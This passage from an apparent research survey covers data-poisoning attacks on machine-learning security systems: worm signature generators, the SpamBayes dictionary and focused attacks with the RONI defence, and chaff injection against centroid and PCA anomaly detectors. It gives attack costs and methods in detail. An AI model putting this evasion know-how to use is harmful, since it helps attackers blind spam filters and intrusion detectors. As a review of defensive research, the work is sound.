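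Chung and Mok used two machines to attack three pages on a University of Texas website. In each round, the machines sent 30 random pieces of the request for a page over 50 connections each. Chung and Mok had already blacklisted every block from the requests for these three pages and five related ones. With pieces of 80 to 160 bytes, a single round was very likely to succeed under all reasonable settings of Autograph, and one signature was enough to block the page.

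Chung and Mok ran Autograph offline, on the attack traffic alone. On a live network, traffic from other scans and worms would reduce the attack's share of the suspicious pool, though they expected that 20 machines sending more copies would overcome this. The signatures blocked mainly requests from Internet Explorer, because the text of a request differs between browsers. An attacker would have to repeat the attack for other browsers.

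Chung and Mok argued that the natural defence, testing each new signature against a stored corpus of normal traffic, would take too much memory and time. They also doubted the value of comparing signatures across several networks, which fails if the attacker targets all of them at once, and of asking a person to approve each signature, which gives up the speed that automation was meant to provide.

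In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argued that the corpus check has a more basic weakness. They presented two attacks that it cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and tested them on Polygraph and on Hamsa, a newer signature generator. They estimated that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

### Hamsa's guarantee

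Li, Sanghi and colleagues (2006), in *Hamsa*, claimed "provable attack resilience" for their generator. Their model lets the attacker put any bytes in a worm flow as long as the flow contains the worm's invariants. They proved limits on both false positives and false negatives when the invariants are rare enough in normal traffic. The limit on false negatives weakens as the suspicious pool gets noisier.

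They also constructed an example in which 1% noise would defeat Polygraph's clustering. The pool contains 99 copies of each of three versions of a worm, plus three normal flows. Each normal flow shares four tokens with one version, while the three versions share only three invariants. Polygraph therefore merges each version with its normal flow and loses the invariants, as it did with the fake flows. Hamsa finds the correct signature. It was also tens to hundreds of times faster than Polygraph, and processed 500 suspicious flows with 20% noise in six seconds.

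Hamsa builds a signature one token at a time, giving priority to tokens that occur in the largest number of suspicious flows. It stops as soon as the signature causes few enough false positives in the innocuous pool. This leaves out most red herrings. Newsome and colleagues reported that, with 400 spurious tokens, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm flows and Polygraph missed 70%.

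They also noted that the guaranteed limit on false negatives applies only to worm flows already in the suspicious pool, so it does not cover a worm that changes afterwards. Hamsa can still choose a spurious token if it is rare in normal traffic and at least as common among suspicious flows as the invariants.

An attacker who uses dropped red herrings against Hamsa has to know which tokens Hamsa chose, and can only guess if Hamsa breaks ties unpredictably. But an attacker who can plant fake flows can make some spurious tokens more common than others, and Hamsa will then probably choose the most common first. According to Newsome and colleagues, *n* fake flows could force up to *n* rounds of relearning.

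### Perfect labels and the 2008 lower bounds

Newsome and colleagues had recommended using dynamic taint analysis to label flows, so that fake ones would be kept out. A monitor runs the vulnerable server software and tracks incoming data through the program to detect whether the data takes control of it. This identifies exploits very accurately but slows the server considerably, so it is better suited to labelling training samples than to filtering all traffic. It would also keep out the harmless web requests in the Autograph attack.

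Li and colleagues objected that few copies of a worm circulate early in an outbreak, so a monitored machine is unlikely to receive one, whereas a busy router carries much more traffic. Taint analysis also does not protect against red herrings, because a worm flow with spurious tokens is still a real exploit.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that an attacker can force any generator that learns from such byte patterns, whatever its algorithm, to make a minimum number of mistakes, even if every label is correct. They assumed that the true signature consists of *n* tokens, all of which must be present. For each true token, the attacker creates equally plausible decoys, making *r* candidates including the true one. Flows arrive one at a time, and the generator classifies each before receiving the correct label.

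If a signature has *n* tokens, each with *r* candidates, an attacker can force a deterministic generator to make at least *n* × log₂ *r* mistakes. The attacker sends a flow that contains half of the remaining candidates for one token and all the candidates for the others. The flow is malicious only if the true token is in the included half, and the earlier samples don't determine whether it is. Either classification may therefore be wrong, and the correction eliminates only half of the remaining candidates for that one token.

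The minimum rises sharply if the generator must avoid one kind of error completely. With four true tokens and 100 decoys for each, or 400 decoys in total, the formulas in the slides by Venkataraman and colleagues give:

| What the generator may get wrong | Formula | Mistakes an attacker can force |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error | *n* × log₂ *r* | About 27 |
| False negatives only | *n* × (*r* − 1) | 400 |
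| False positives only | *r*^*n* − 1 | About 104 million |

The figure of 400 matches the dropped red herring attack. Polygraph's conjunction learner keeps every token it has not yet ruled out, which avoids false positives but lets the attacker eliminate decoys one at a time. A learner that allows some false positives could make far fewer mistakes. The existing Winnow algorithm has a mistake bound of about *n* × (log *r* + log *n*), close to the minimum. If all 27 mistakes were missed worm flows, the spread model above would give an infected share of about 2.7% instead of 33%.

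These bounds are consistent with Hamsa's guarantee, because they count mistakes on new flows while the guarantee covers flows already collected. The generator can still learn the true signature eventually, since the invariants cannot change and each mistake brings it closer. Randomising the algorithm could at most halve the minimum number of mistakes, to an average of about 13 in this example.

Venkataraman and colleagues also found a more favourable case, in which the generator has to be right only about malicious flows and the kinds of normal traffic that regularly occur. If at most half of the true tokens ever appear together in normal traffic, the minimum number of mistakes falls to log₂ *r*, or about 7, for a common class of signatures that use weighted sums of tokens. Learning from byte patterns may therefore work for exploits that look very different from normal traffic, provided few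 labels are wrong.

A learner could also leave some records unclassified. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes one that classifies a record only when the opposite label would cause a large drop in a score based on earlier records. Under certain conditions on that score, the number of mistakes has a fixed limit and the expected number of abstentions is also bounded. A network using such a learner would still need a rule for handling unclassified flows.

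### Analysing the program instead of the bytes

Newsome and colleagues saw more promise in identifying which parts of a request cause the exploit. A monitor that follows the request through the server software can exclude red herrings, because they don't affect the outcome. It can also detect conditions that a list of tokens cannot express, such as the minimum length a field must have to overflow a buffer.

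Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, developed this idea by deriving signatures from the flaw in the program. In principle, such a signature matches every input that exploits the flaw and no others, so the worm's author cannot distort it by adding extra content. However, the defender needs the vulnerable software and has to analyse how it runs, which makes this method harder to deploy than a monitor that only reads network traffic.

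## Spam filtering, 2008: the attacks on SpamBayes

Newsome and colleagues predicted that their correlated outlier attack would also work against Bayesian spam filters, but did not test this. These filters learn from a user's own mail how strongly each word suggests spam. They became popular after the programmer Paul Graham proposed the method in 2002, and people were soon arguing about whether spammers could "poison" them.

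### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

The phrase covered two attacks. A spammer can pad a sales pitch with harmless words so that a trained filter lets it through, which is evasion. Or the spammer can try to corrupt the word counts the filter learns from, which is data poisoning. Padding can also poison a filter by accident, because a user who reports a padded message adds its harmless words to the filter's record of spam.

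Opinions on whether poisoning worked tended to follow commercial interests. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it did. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that poisoning had little effect. Paul Graham was also doubtful. He argued that padding works only if its words are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names, and that spammers cannot know these words. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filtering rate was still over 99.7%. But Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, wrote that Bayesian filters had lost favour, partly because of "real and imagined vulnerabilities".

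Graham-Cumming had tested two padding attacks in 2004 on POPFile, the spam filter he worked on. In the first, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 spams to a single user, each with random words and a "web bug", a remote image that reveals whether a message has arrived. A second Bayesian filter used this feedback to identify a small set of words that could get a spam delivered. Blocking remote images prevents this attack.

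Other researchers got mixed results. Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 50 common English words to a spam email got it past SpamBayes but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, also pointed out that common words should have nearly neutral scores, and that SpamBayes ignores words with such scores. In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that adding words worked if they were typical of legitimate mail, and that retraining the filter stopped the attack.

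However, retraining on padded spam also makes the padding words look more like spam to the filter. Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University had measured this effect in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used for training and testing. The share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 16% to 33% in one test and from 6% to 16% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried to poison a filter so that it would let spam through. His filter estimated how typical a word is of spam by the fraction of spam messages that contained it. He sent the filter spam containing a single random eight-letter word, a different one each time. Each message increased the total number of spam messages and so slightly lowered the estimate for every genuine spam word. The attack needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. The poison made up about 97% of the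 mail the filter processed during the test. It also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Five months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) described a way to "blind" POPFile with one word. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reported Berkeley experiments on SpamBayes that made his claim of impracticality harder to defend.

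### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes was a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. It splits each email, including the headers, into tokens, which are mostly words. It then gives each token *w* a raw score:

P(*w*) = spam share / (spam share + ham share).

The spam share is the fraction of training spam that contains *w*, and the ham share is the fraction of legitimate training mail ("ham") that contains it. A word that occurs only in ham scores 0, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1.

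A raw score based on one or two emails is unreliable, so SpamBayes smooths it:

f(*w*) = (*s* × *x* + N(*w*) × P(*w*)) / (*s* + N(*w*)).

Here N(*w*) is the number of training emails that contain the word, *x* is the score assumed in advance for any word, and *s* is the weight of that assumption. If *x* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, a word that has appeared in a single spam scores 0.75 instead of 1. After 100 spams it would score 0.995.

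To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, and it ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the *n* remaining scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(*w*))

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(*w*)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

In these formulas, χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. If most tokens score close to 1, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If most tokens score close to 0, I is close to 0. Strong evidence both that a message is spam and that it is legitimate gives a score near 0.5.

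By default, SpamBayes labels an email "ham" if its score is at most 0.15, "spam" if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox, but either way, a filter that labels everything "unsure" saves the user no work. Nelson and colleagues considered ham labelled "unsure" nearly as harmful as ham labelled "spam", because the user has to search through spam to find either.

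### What 101 emails do to one word

Suppose the training set contains 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the ham messages (1%) and 5 of the spam messages (0.1%). Its raw score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, so the word is good evidence that an email is legitimate.

The attacker now sends 101 emails that contain the word, and the owner trains the filter on them as spam. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.08%. It still occurs in 1% of legitimate messages, so its score becomes 2.08/3.08, or about 0.675, and the filter treats it as evidence of spam.

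Rarer words move further:

| Training emails containing the word | Raw score before | Raw score after 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ham, 100 spam | 0.091 | 0.165 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.091 | 0.675 |
| 10 ham, 1 spam | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| None | None | 1 |

The last row matters because new emails often contain names and terms that the filter has never seen. SpamBayes would normally give these words the neutral starting score, but after the attack it treats them as strong evidence of spam.

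SpamBayes combines the scores of an email's significant words into a message score. If an email has ten significant words that all score 0.091, its message score is almost exactly 0, and SpamBayes labels it "ham". If all ten rise to 0.675, the message score rises to 0.84, which is "unsure". If all ten rise to 0.909, the message score is almost exactly 1, which is "spam".

### Getting the emails into the training set

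Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation trains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation always labels the attack emails as spam when training the filter.

The attack emails, like the worm flows with red herrings, are correctly labelled poison. They are unsolicited and come from a stranger, so an owner who checks every label by hand would still train on them as spam. An owner who retrains only on the filter's mistakes is somewhat safer, because the attacker then has to write emails that the current filter also misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to do this but did not test it. They also left out the possibility that someone might inspect the training data and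 remove suspicious emails.

An attacker could also train the filter to accept spam if they could get mail labelled as ham, as spammers later tried to do at Gmail with false reports. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack of this type. The attacker sends "pseudospam", which has harmless text, such as a newspaper article, but headers typical of the attacker's real spam. If users treat these emails as legitimate, the filter learns to trust the headers. When the attacker controlled less than 10% of the training data in the paper's tests, users saw almost 90% of the spam that the attacker wanted delivered. Unlike the two attacks of 2008, this integrity attack depends on users mislabelling mail or not bothering to correct the filter.

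### Dictionary and focused attacks

Both 2008 attacks are availability attacks, and the dictionary attack is the indiscriminate one. Each attack email contains a whole dictionary, so training on it raises the spam score of nearly every word the victim's correspondents might use. A spammer gains only indirectly, when users tired of losing legitimate mail switch the filter off or start searching the spam folder.

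Nelson and colleagues used two word lists. One was the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an older system of online discussion groups. The lists share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also includes slang and common misspellings, which people use in email.

The focused attack is targeted at blocking one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the competitor's name and the names of its products and employees. Bids often follow a template, which makes these words easier to guess. The attacker can also find likely words in public sources. When the press reported Graham-Cumming's 10,000-message experiment, Montanaro (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, remarked that Graham-Cumming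 could have taken the words from his own web pages and mailing list posts instead.

Nelson and colleagues derived both attacks from a single optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the words of an attack email **a** to maximise the expected score of the next legitimate email **m**:

max over **a** of E[I_**a**(**m**)], with **m** drawn from **p**.

I_**a** is the message score after the filter has trained on **a**, and **p** gives the probability that each word appears in the next email. The vector **p** therefore represents what the attacker knows. The solution rests on two observations:

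1. Adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word.
2. Raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it.

Adding another word to the attack email can therefore only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the next email treats all words as equally likely, so the best attack email contains every possible word. Nobody can send such an email, but a dictionary approximates it. An attacker who knows exactly which words the next email will contain gains nothing from including others, so the best short attack email contains just those words. Most attackers have partial knowledge. The Usenet list, for example, uses knowledge of how people write online.

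The second observation is not strictly true of SpamBayes, because the filter uses at most 150 words and ignores neutral ones. A change in one word's score can change which words count, and this occasionally lowers the message score. The attacks are therefore optimal against a slightly simplified filter. The first observation is also slightly inaccurate, because each attack email increases the total amount of spam, which slightly lowers the scores of words that the attack leaves out. Nelson and colleagues saw this in their focused attacks, but the scores of the included words rose by much more than the others fell.

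### Results on the TREC corpus

The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails that Cormack and Lynam had assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The collection is based on email from the energy company Enron and contains 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. For the dictionary attacks, Nelson and colleagues drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They trained SpamBayes on nine tenths of each inbox plus the attack emails, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been the test set.

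The Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham with 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages. The Aspell attack did less damage. Nelson and colleagues also simulated the ideal attack, with emails containing every token in the data, and SpamBayes soon labelled all ham as spam. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter after any of the three attacks.

The 2009 abstract gives the 1% as a share of the spam training messages only, but the 101 emails in this experiment are 1% of all the training messages and 2% of the spam.

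In 2010, the Berkeley group published a breakdown of the errors from tests on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with the same 1% poison fraction.

| Attack | Ham labelled "ham" | Ham labelled "unsure" | Ham labelled "spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

About ten Usenet emails caused the filter to misdirect more than half of the legitimate mail. The poisoned filter labelled at least 98% of spam correctly under all three attacks, up from 80% before, because the attacks also raised the scores of words in spam.

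To test the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 ham messages and assumed the attacker would correctly guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. The attack emails had headers copied from real spam. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the classification of 12 of the 20 targets (60%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 36% to 81%. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

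The poison fraction in this experiment is also uncertain. Nelson and colleagues report an inbox of 5,000 messages and say that the 300 attack emails were 16% of the original training emails. But 300 is only 6% of 5,000, and would be 16% of about 1,900. Because these figures conflict, the result does not reliably show how much poison a focused attack needs.

Other results for the focused attack differ widely. In a second 2008 experiment, with 100 attack emails in a 5,000-message inbox and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attack misdirected the target 32% of the time. In the 2010 tests, the rate was 94% with the same chance of guessing each word and a poison fraction of only 1%. The 2010 tests used 35 targets and a smaller inbox, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. Better guesses made the attack stronger in all the results, although the exact success rates deserve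 less confidence than those for the dictionary attack.

### One per cent of messages, most of the words

The dictionary attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues noted that when the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the clean data set, and the Aspell version 7 times as many.

By these numbers, an ordinary email in the collection had about 290 tokens and a Usenet attack email about 90,000. An attacker who contributed 2% of the messages therefore wrote about 86% of the text in the training set, and one who contributed 1% wrote about 76%.

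SpamBayes is vulnerable to this because it counts how many emails contain each word. A spam email adds one to the spam count of every word in it, however many there are. A single message with 90,000 different words raises 90,000 counts, while an ordinary email raises a few hundred. The fraction of messages is therefore the right measure of how many emails the attacker has to send, but the fraction of tokens better measures how conspicuous the attack is. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

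### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one filter with the email and one without, then compares how many messages each classifies correctly. If the email causes substantially more errors, RONI removes it from the training data.

In the first test, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, five times, and averaged the results. Adding any one of the dictionary emails to the training messages reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spams tested reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between these two values would have caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the ordinary spam. The small training sets made this easier, because a single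 added email made up almost 5% of the 21 messages and so had a large effect.

The 2010 tests used training sets of 100 messages and confirmed the result. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, along with 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When there was no attack, RONI lowered the share of legitimate emails that the filter classified correctly from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam from 80% to 87%. The researchers suspected that training on some ordinary emails harms the filter more than it helps.

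RONI was far less effective against focused attacks. The 2010 tests give the share of targets that SpamBayes still labelled "ham" when 1% of the training data was poison:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A dictionary email raises the scores of words in almost every message, so the damage shows up in any set of test messages. A focused email raises the scores of words in one message that has not arrived yet, so RONI does not detect it unless the test messages share many of those words. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack emails.

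RONI is also slow because it has to train several filters for every incoming email. In the 2010 tests, this increased training time about a hundredfold, though the code was not optimised. The researchers also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these can resemble legitimate mail more than old spam does. Later researchers designed poisoned data specifically to pass data filters.

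### Thresholds that adapt to the attack

The second defence leaves the poison in the training set and changes the cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham. If spam still scores higher than ham after the attack, the filter could separate them with higher cutoffs.

To find new cutoffs, the defence trains a filter on half of the training data and scores the other half. For each possible threshold *t* it computes

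g(*t*) = spam below *t* / (spam below *t* + ham above *t*).

Both terms count messages on the wrong side of the threshold. Nearly all of these are ham at a low threshold, where g is close to 0, and spam at a high threshold, where g is close to 1. The defence sets the lower cutoff where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which narrows the "unsure" range.

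With the defence in place, the filter never labelled ham as spam, even under heavy attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham as "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the defence had failed to separate ham and spam adequately.

A likely reason is that the attack raises ham scores more than spam scores, since most spam already scores close to 1 and cannot go much higher. The two groups end up closer together, and no pair of cutoffs can restore the original gap. Legitimate mail is safer than before, but the filter no longer removes much spam, which is what a spammer wants.

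### Reactions and a simpler remedy

Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 Dalhousie report, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the attacks within days of their presentation, in a thread titled *interesting paper*. Mason (2008) thought them very similar to those in his own report, and wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He still thought RONI might be worth implementing against the dictionary attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Judging emails by intuition could plausibly work against one containing a whole dictionary, but a focused attack email can look like any other spam.

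Mason also wondered how large the attack emails had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. Neither he nor Nelson and colleagues tested this, but the formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need 90 emails to cover the Usenet list once and 9,090 to cover it 101 times. Poison would then make up 48% of all messages instead of 1%. The extra emails would also increase the total amount of spam, so the word in the earlier example would reach a score of only 0.43 instead of 0.675. SpamBayes ignores scores in that range, so the word would no longer count as evidence of ham, but it would not count as evidence of spam either.

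An attacker facing such a limit could use only the few thousand words that matter most to the victim. The limit would not affect focused attacks, because their emails need only the words of one message.

*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) lists BogoFilter, SpamAssassin and the filter in the Thunderbird email program among the other filters that use the same learning method. They differ from SpamBayes mainly in how they split emails into tokens. The damage from the attacks would depend on how much weight each product gives to the learned score. SpamAssassin, for instance, combines it with other tests, so a poisoned word count might change fewer of its final decisions.

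## Network anomaly detectors that retrain on live traffic

An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like, whereas spam filters and worm signature generators compare malicious examples with legitimate ones. The detector flags whatever lies far from normal, so it can catch new attacks. Normal traffic changes over time, so the owner has to keep retraining the detector on recent traffic, and there is far too much of it to label by hand. An attacker can therefore send records that shift the model a little at each retraining, until it treats a planned intrusion as normal. The 2006 taxonomy classes this as an integrity attack, usually a targeted one.

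### The cost of moving a mean

The simplest case is the sphere that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006, which has a fixed radius R around the mean of all the records accepted so far. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, gave a short proof of what an attack on it costs, a result they credit to Nelson and Joseph (2006):

1. The detector starts with N records. The attacker adds one on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion, at a distance R from the mean.
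2. The mean now covers N + 1 records, so it moves by R/(N + 1).
3. The attacker puts the next record on the new edge, which moves the mean by R/(N + 2), and so on.
4. After M poison records, the mean has moved D radii, where D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M). This sum is at most ln((N + M)/N).

Solving for M gives the minimum that Barreno and colleagues stated:

M ≥ N × (e^D − 1).

With 1,000 initial records, an attacker needs about 19,000 poison records to move the mean by three radii. The third radius takes about 12,700 of them, because the mean by then includes the attacker's earlier records as well as the genuine ones, so each new record moves it less.

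The formula assumes that the detector retrains after every record. If it retrains only T times during the attack, all the poison records in a batch must lie on the edge of the same sphere, and the minimum becomes N × ((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1). The attacker therefore needs fewer records when the attack spans more retrainings. Moving the mean by three radii takes about 21,000 poison records over 52 retrainings, 34,000 over ten and 255,000 over four. Three retrainings are never enough, because each moves the mean by less than one radius.

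### Detectors that forget old traffic

Kloft and Laskov objected that a practical detector cannot keep all its past data, because it would adapt more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. They studied detectors that hold a fixed number of records, *n*, and discard one whenever a new one arrives. They compared three rules for choosing what to discard:

- "Random-out" removes a record at random.
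- "Average-out" subtracts the current mean instead of any actual record, so the detector has to store only the mean.
- "Nearest-out" removes the record most similar to the new one.

With average-out, every poison record moves the mean by R/*n*, however many came before it. Random-out moves it by the same amount on average. The number of poison records needed therefore grows in proportion to the distance the attacker wants to move the mean, rather than exponentially.

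| Distance to move the mean | Poison records if the detector keeps everything (N = 1,000) | Poison records with average-out (*n* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that always discards its oldest record would be even weaker, because it would discard the genuine traffic first. By the same reasoning, an attacker who supplied all the new traffic could move the detector three radii with about 1,700 records.

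Under nearest-out, an attacker who keeps adding records in the same place mostly replaces their own earlier ones, which barely moves the mean. The attacker can move it further by placing each new record where it displaces an old one that lies much further back. Kloft and Laskov computed the best such position at each step of a simulated 500-step attack on a detector holding 100 artificial records, and the mean moved at a steady rate. With few features per record, the attack made about as much progress as against a detector that keeps everything. With 100 features, it came close to the average-out rate, because records with many features lie far from even their nearest neighbors.

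Kloft and Laskov then tried the attack on 2,950 normal requests to a web server at a German research institute. For intrusions, they used 69 examples from 20 classes, generated with the Metasploit testing toolkit. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. The attacker had to turn each computed position into an actual request, which Kloft and Laskov did approximately by joining pieces of normal requests. This roughly halved the speed of the attack, but it still succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the initial records.

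The main reason is that the real exploits were already close to the sphere. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, they lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it. At these distances, it hardly matters whether the detector discards old data, as the first row of the table shows. The exponential growth in the attacker's effort protects only against intrusions that look very different from normal traffic.

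### A cap on the attacker's share of traffic

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker supplies every new record. On a working network, genuine traffic also arrives and pulls the mean back. Kloft and Laskov analysed this case for average-out, assuming the attacker contributes a share ν of the incoming records.

Suppose the mean has moved D radii from its original position. A poison record pushes it 1/*n* of a radius further. A genuine record lies, on average, at the original position, so it pulls the mean back by D/*n*. The two effects cancel when

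ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, or D = ν/(1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, the attacker's share of the traffic limits how far the mean moves on average. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic, 0.25 for one with 20% and a full radius for one with 50%. With a large window, the actual displacement stays close to the average. To shift the sphere far enough to include an intrusion D radii outside it, an attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D). The Kearns and Li limit has the same form and also describes a balance between false and genuine examples.

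For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the formula gives a minimum poison share of 15.2% of traffic. In a simulation, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across the 20 classes, the minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. An attacker would have to send roughly 58,000 to 179,000 poison requests a day to a site that receives a million genuine ones, and the site's owner might notice. On a quiet server, a few hundred requests a day could make up the same share.

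The limit assumes that the detector accepts all genuine traffic throughout the attack. But as the sphere moves towards the intrusion, genuine requests on the far side may fall outside it. The detector would not retrain on these requests, so they would no longer pull the mean back. It would also raise false alarms about them, alerting the owner. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived a further limit that applies when the false positive rate must stay below a set level, and found this protection practical in tests on real web traffic.

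These results apply to detectors based on a mean. The Purdue thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poison records needed to hide an anomaly from three other methods: one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around the normal data, and DBSCAN and LOF, which look for records in sparse regions. It checks these estimates against the number needed to hide real anomalies in standard test data.

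### Hiding a flood from principal component analysis

Network traffic varies much more in some directions than in others, but a sphere has the same radius in every direction. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that accounts for this variation. It monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, for unusual volumes, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target). *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) shows how to poison this detector.

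The data came from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. Every five minutes, the detector records the traffic on 54 links, including the links into and out of each site. Each record is a list of 54 numbers, and a week contains 2,016 records. Traffic volumes on the links largely rise and fall together, for example between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of links along which the traffic varies most. The detector keeps the four strongest combinations as its model of normal traffic. It splits each new record into a part that these four account for and a remainder, called the residual. The detector raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

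A flood from one site to another adds traffic to every link on the route between them. This pattern is not normally among the four strongest, so most of the flood ends up in the residual. Before the flood begins, the attacker tries to make the pattern look like normal variation by sending "chaff", meaningless traffic of varying volume, along the same route while the detector is collecting its training data.

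As a simplified example, suppose traffic varies in only two independent ways, and the detector keeps only the stronger one. A daily rhythm has a standard deviation of 10 units and a variance of 100. Traffic along the attacker's route has a standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4. The detector keeps the daily rhythm, so a flood of 30 units along the route leaves a residual of 30. The attacker then adds either 0 or 24 units of chaff to each record, with equal probability. This adds 24²/4 = 144 to the variance along the route, raising it to 148. PCA now ranks the route above the daily rhythm, so the detector keeps the route instead, and the flood leaves no residual. Adding a constant 24 units of chaff would have had no effect, because PCA measures variation around the mean.

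In a real network, the chaff usually tilts the model only partway towards the route, so the residual shrinks but doesn't disappear. Rubinstein and colleagues tested two ways of adding chaff for a week before the flood. "Scaled Bernoulli" randomly adds either nothing or a fixed amount, as in the example. "Add-More-If-Bigger" adds chaff when the link at the compromised site is busier than average, and adds more as traffic increases. The second method worked better, probably because chaff that rises and falls with the existing traffic reinforces its variation. The attacker has to control a site on the backbone but needs to observe only the traffic there.

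| Chaff added before the flood | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% more traffic on the links of the route, for one week | About 8% |
| 10% more traffic on these links, for one week | 24% |
| Chaff increased by stages over three weeks, with traffic growing 5% a week | 50% |

The percentages of added traffic measure volume, not the fraction of training records poisoned. Scaled Bernoulli alters about half of the 2,016 training records, so its poison fraction is around 50% even when it adds very little traffic. An attacker on a backbone link can alter many records with little effort, so the volume of chaff reflects the effort an attack takes and its risk of discovery better than the poison fraction does.

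The last row of the table is the gradual version, which Rubinstein and colleagues called "Boiling Frog". The detector retrains every week. In the first week the attacker adds only a little chaff, and the new model treats that much variation as normal. The larger amount added the next week then stands out less than it would have against the original model. The attacker with the sphere does the same thing by placing each record on the newest edge. Growth of 5% a week adds up to at most 16% over three weeks, which an owner could easily attribute to growing demand.

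Rubinstein and colleagues found no benefit in keeping more than four combinations to prevent the chaff from pushing out the normal ones. A larger model can also capture the attacker's pattern, and a flood that fits the model leaves no residual.

### ANTIDOTE

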